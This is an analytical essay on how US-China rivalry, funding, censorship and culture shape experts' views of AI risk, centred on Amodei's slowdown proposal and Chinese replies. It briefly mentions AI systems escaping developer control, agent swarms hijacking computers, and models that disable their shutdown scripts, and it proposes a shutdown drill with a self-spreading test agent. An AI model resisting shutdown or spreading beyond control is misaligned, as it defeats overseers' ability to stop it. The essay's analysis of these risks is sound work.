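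Rivalry also supports a security argument for developing AI. Some Chinese commentators say that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity (不发展是最大的不安全). This argument has substance in the case of cyberattacks. If a rival can find security flaws in a country's power grid faster than the country's own engineers can, that country has good reason to want the same tool. Mint reports that after Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match the model's hacking ability. CNA reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

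The defensive argument for catching up fails for loss of control. If Mythos-class systems might escape their developers' control, building one in a second country creates another place where that could happen. A Chinese expert could therefore support catching up to defend against American hackers and still think that it makes a runaway AI more likely.

American politicians reason in much the same way. CBS News quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as warning that hasty regulation would lose the race to China, "a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones. Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, told CBS that American leaders think AI is risky but put technological competition first when they think about China. Leaders in both countries put winning ahead of the danger, so that priority can't by itself explain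 a difference between them. It might explain a difference between the two countries' scientists, if rivalry restrains what scientists say in one country more than in the other.

### Amodei's proposal

The best case for studying how rivalry affects the debate is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that the head of Anthropic published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

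He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

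*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes the third step of Amodei's plan as having four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei wrote that coordination would require China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. According to CBS News, he wanted democracies to stay as far ahead as they could, because a big lead would give them time to slow down.

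An American company that slows down to work on safety can delay by no more than its lead over its closest Chinese rival without falling behind. If it would reach some dangerous level of ability in 12 months and the rival in 18, it has at most six extra months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and a policy paper that Anthropic had published in May called for locking in a lead of the same length, 12 to 24 months. Estimates of the actual lead in hacking ability ranged from about four months to ten.

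He could get the rest of the time from a larger lead or a Chinese slowdown. But chip controls, the main tool for enlarging the lead, make a Chinese slowdown harder to negotiate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's problem in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Washington wants cooperation on safety while it withholds computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

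The arithmetic holds only if the Chinese company advances at the same speed whatever the Americans do, and it may not. Days before the essay appeared, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' output. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said distillation was a common practice. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the more an American slowdown would also slow China, and the less reason Amodei has to fear that a rival would overtake.

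### What the replies dispute

Chinese newspapers and the foreign ministry attacked the essay within two days, but mostly did not dispute its account of the danger. *Targeting China's AI*, an editorial published in the state tabloid Global Times the day after the essay, listed "the danger of technological runaway" among the challenges that face all humanity. It described the proposal as a Cold War playbook and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control.

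A China Daily editorial, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, accused the companies of trying to hold China back, win friendlier regulation at home and keep investors excited. It also said that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Trump, by contrast, rejected the warnings themselves, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

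| Who, in September 2026 | On the danger | On the proposal or its backers |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times, 13 September | Runaway technology is a challenge for all humanity | A plan to contain China |
| China Daily, 14 September | Some risks are too big for either country alone | A "coordinated play" against Chinese competition |
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry, 14 and 15 September | Countries should strengthen safeguards against AI getting out of control | "Fearmongering" that disrupts global governance |
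| Global Times, 18 September | "Legitimate safety concerns" need global discussion | A way for leading companies to keep their dominance |
| Donald Trump, mid-September | A "hoax" | A "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China |

Guo was most likely objecting to fear of China rather than fear of AI when he spoke of "fearmongering," the phrase that sounds most like a denial of the danger. The Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The expert who used the words "hostile" and "groundless" in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) was responding to the same claim.

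The replies are weak evidence of what Chinese AI scientists think. Global Times, a state newspaper that chooses whom it quotes, interviewed analysts at policy institutes and universities and didn't describe any of them as building AI models. The replies do show that the official press could attack an American proposal without claiming that AI is safe.

Their case about motives has some merit. Global Times reports that Amodei's essay came out the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a share sale valuing it at about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that Anthropic could present any slowdown in its revenue as responsible leadership. The timing proves little about Amodei's motives, since he had warned the Senate about existential risk three years earlier. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, made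 the better argument that audits and safety tests cost money that established companies can afford and newcomers can't, so the rules would protect the leaders even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

Americans raised the same objections. David Sacks, a former White House official, called the proposal regulatory capture, an industry's attempt to get rules that serve itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself.

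Chinese readers may also underestimate how sincere Amodei is. A ChinaTalk writer describes talking at a machine learning conference in Seoul with a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. The writer explained that Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarian rule, thinks AI will bring enormous power, and concludes that democracies must have it first. The attendee was baffled that this was the whole explanation. According to the writer, analysts in Beijing look for explanations in balance sheets and polls, so they often miss American convictions.

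Sincerity would not reassure Beijing much anyway. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the American newsletter ChinAI accuses Anthropic of holding its views on China as articles of faith. It notes that Anthropic's May paper offers two futures, one with a commanding American lead and one with the two countries neck and neck, and treats the second as "authoritarian AI leadership". If a tie counts as an American defeat, Chinese officials have little to gain from agreeing to hold their position.

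In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still supported talks with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### Who would accept a mutual slowdown?

An expert can oppose slowing down because they think the danger is small or because they think a rival would take advantage. Their reaction to an offer of a mutual, verified slowdown would show which reason applies.

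Suppose a country would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and an expert thinks the chance of one is 10 percent if both countries race, 9 percent if only one slows and 4 percent if both do. A country that slows loses 2 units in delayed benefits, plus 3 more if its rival keeps going. The expert opposes slowing alone, because the country would lose 5 units to reduce its expected loss from catastrophe by 1. The expert favours slowing together, because each country would lose 2 units to reduce that expected loss by 6. Someone who thinks each probability is a tenth as large would oppose both, because even a mutual slowdown would reduce the expected loss by only 0.6 units.

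The Chinese students in Corvino and Li's study fit the first pattern fairly well. More of them opposed a pause than supported one, but most thought AI would not develop safely without US-China cooperation. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose essay spread widely in September, reasoned similarly about his own work, though he was not writing about extinction. He wrote that if he slacked off, other companies would develop their models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

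No government has made Beijing such an offer. Amodei's version would leave the chip controls in place, and Chinese officials have not proposed one of their own. Wang told CBS that China's government sees the idea of slowing down as an American effort to assert dominance. A Chinese official could refuse Amodei's terms whether or not they believed AI posed a catastrophic risk.

The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race in more detail. In one situation, which the preprint calls "Subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it, as Amodei fears. In the model, this ends when the country behind comes to think a catastrophe would be worse than it had believed, but reducing its chip supply doesn't end it. If the model is right, persuading Chinese experts that the danger is real would do more for a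 slowdown than restricting their hardware, and their beliefs about the facts would matter even in a contest for power.

### Money, careers and permission

What people say publicly about AI risk also depends on who funds them. ChinaTalk explains that Beijing's rules make independent safety work hard to fund. The 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership. The Overseas NGO Law, from the same year, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and it puts public security authorities in charge. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to getting that share from within China.

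| Charitable giving in 2023 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |

Safety research in China is therefore largely the state's job, and the institutions that do it have other priorities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, also builds models. A ChinaTalk article concludes that a lack of resources, rather than ideology, is the main bottleneck.

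Funding could have a large effect on how concerned each country's experts appear to be. If 1,000 graduates in each country wanted to work on catastrophic risk, and American donors paid for 400 posts while Chinese institutions paid for 40, ten times as many American specialists would be writing papers and giving interviews. A foreign reader would conclude that Americans care far more, even though graduates in both countries were equally concerned.

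Still, the law can't be the whole explanation. China has 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion, and ChinaTalk says one or two of them could finance a sizeable field. Scientific research is a permitted cause that receives about a tenth of donations, and 70 percent of the largest philanthropists give to education. A billionaire could probably endow a university centre for AI safety without offending anyone. No donor has created a Chinese equivalent of Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of safety work, which suggests that rich people in China are less interested in the subject or see it as the government's responsibility.

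China's limits on dissent affect some statements more than others. In his essay, Liu broke off a passage about communism and joked that the censors might not pass it otherwise. He wrote freely about AI replacing him, and DeepSeek did not ask him to take the essay down. Warning about loss of control has been fairly safe since Xi began doing it. Supporting Amodei's plan was riskier in the week that state newspapers called it containment, but Zeng Yi still warned that month that the danger of extinction was growing. So a Chinese scientist's silence about slowing down is poor evidence of what he thinks, though his silence about the danger is somewhat better.

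Chinese company heads had another reason to be cautious about what they said. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) notes that they stayed discreet while their American counterparts called for a slowdown, and that the Party worries most about its grip on politics. A founder who made his own product sound uncontrollable would give the Party more reason to worry.

American experts face pressures too, and some push towards alarm. A researcher whose grant or job depends on the danger being large has a reason not to conclude that it is small. ChinaTalk's writer estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon, once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Much of the money for studying the danger of those companies' products would then come from the companies' success.

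Companies have reasons both to play down the dangers of their products and to emphasise them, because dangerous-sounding products can frighten customers but also impress investors. A Fudan University analysis of an earlier policy essay by Amodei argues that he was also presenting Anthropic's work on legislation to investors as a head start in complying with the law. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer that American hostility towards China was preventing researchers in the two countries from talking to each other. He may be right, but he also has a commercial reason to say so, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China.

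Pressures in China probably hide some experts' concern, and American donors probably magnify concern in the United States, so experts' published views probably differ more than their beliefs. But rivalry also affects Americans' willingness to slow down, which a survey of risk estimates would miss. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, makes the slowdown depend on staying ahead of China.

### Does Chinese culture fear machines less?

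A popular explanation for the gap is cultural. People in the West have long told stories, such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, in which a creation turns on its maker. According to this argument, Chinese traditions draw a less sharp line between humans and the rest of nature, so a thinking machine seems less like an enemy. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says that warnings of an AI doomsday feel "remote and distinctly Western" to many people in China.

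Cultural differences do appear in the images experts use. Liu described the future he feared by referring to *Cyberpunk 2077*, a Polish video game in which corporations dominate society, and did not mention a machine revolt. But the example also shows that Chinese engineers share much of the West's popular culture. One of China's own best-selling novels, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, is about a more advanced alien civilisation that sets out to take the Earth. A reader who can imagine those aliens has no cultural difficulty imagining a superintelligence that doesn't care about people.

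Timing is a bigger problem for the cultural explanation. Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese official documents went from no mention of runaway AI to repeated warnings about it, and centuries-old traditions can't easily account for such a fast change. Culture also can't explain why Zeng Yi and Wang Weiguang, who grew up in the same country, disagree so completely, though it could still affect the average view. A researcher could test this by surveying AI scientists in Taiwan and Singapore, where many people share Chinese traditions but live under different governments. If culture matters most, their answers should be close to those of their colleagues in Beijing.

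Experience with technology seems at least as plausible an explanation as ancient philosophy for why the Chinese public is more enthusiastic about AI than the American public, though it too is a guess. Most Chinese adults have seen new technology arrive together with rising incomes, while many Americans associate it with lost jobs and social media.

### Trust that the state can pull the plug

The Straits Times article, which first ran in the New York Times, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, imposing an internet blackout and arresting those responsible. People who find that believable have less reason to fear losing control of AI. In KPMG's survey, Chinese respondents trusted existing safeguards far more than Americans did.

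This explanation concerns a disagreement about facts. Two experts could care equally about survival, growth and national strength and still disagree about whether a shutdown would work. Evidence could settle that disagreement, as it could settle disagreements over timing.

The Chinese state has unusual powers. After riots in 2009, it cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months. But it could shut down an AI system only if someone noticed the problem in time, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in July, and if it controlled every computer running the system. Global Times reports that Chinese models make up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and that users have built more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Beijing can't shut down copies of those models running in Brazil or Germany.

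Officials must also be willing to accept the disruption of a shutdown. If the State Council reaches its AI Plus target of 90 percent adoption by 2030, turning off AI could mean shutting down hospitals, factories and tax offices. AI Plus therefore weakens one of the main reasons for feeling safe about it, which is that officials could turn AI off.

TC260 seems less confident than the public that switching off an AI would solve the problem, since it describes models that disable their shutdown scripts. About a third of the researchers in Field's survey shared the public's confidence. A drill would be more informative than either opinion. Engineers could spread a harmless test agent across several cloud providers, give it a reason to keep running, and measure how long the authorities took to find and stop every copy.

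### The climate comparison

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) thinks China's priorities can change, because they did on climate change. China was a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, but resisted binding commitments for years. Its peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent. In 2007 President Hu Jintao told other leaders that developed countries should cut emissions first, because for developing countries the economy was the "first task" (第一要务). TC260 uses the same phrase about development in the 2026 edition of its Framework.

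Some Chinese commentators went further and described a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), a Western plot to use climate change to slow China's growth. Chan traces the turning point to a four-year study by twelve government agencies, published in 2006, which found that warming already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply. By 2011 clean technology was a core part of the five-year plan, and the talk of conspiracy had faded, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan concludes that Chinese officials will take large-scale AI risks seriously once the risks look like a domestic problem instead of a foreign demand, even if the officials don't expect superintelligence soon.

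The comparison fits the September exchange well, which also involved a Western warning, a suspicion of containment and an appeal to development. China starts from a better position this time, because the newspapers that attacked Amodei agreed that AI could get out of control, whereas the climate sceptics called climate change a hoax. Matt Sheehan's idea of "AI safety in parallel", which he describes to CBS, relies on the same kind of self-interest. Each country would reduce the danger for its own security, whatever the other did.

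Chan's account of the cause is open to doubt. Hu gave his speech the year after the study came out, so its findings did not change the official position right away. By the time policy changed, China could lead in making solar panels and batteries and use them to import less oil. Chan replies that energy security can't explain China's efforts to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. But in 2024 China started building more coal-fired capacity than in any year since 2015. Scientific belief and industrial advantage were both reasons to move to clean energy, so it is hard to tell which had more influence on policy.

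For AI, economic interests and reducing risk may conflict. Selling safety tests could become a business, but a small one compared with selling models, and slowing down would cost money immediately. Researchers could count droughts in Chinese provinces for the climate study, but no runaway AI has yet done serious harm in China. The American tool that could take over WeChat accounts might alarm officials as a drought would, but it would mainly make them worry about hackers.

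China also took 23 years to get from the founding of the climate panel to its 2011 plan. In his warning, Amodei allowed 6 to 12 months. Even if the true period is ten times longer, China would act too late if it changed its mind about AI risk as slowly as it did about climate.

Partial success also helps less with AI than with climate change. When one country cuts its emissions by a tenth, the world warms a little less, whatever other countries do. But if one careless developer can release an AI system that nobody can stop, the others' caution may not help. Other governments can also estimate China's emissions from its output of coal, steel and cement, whereas the New Indian Express article points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.
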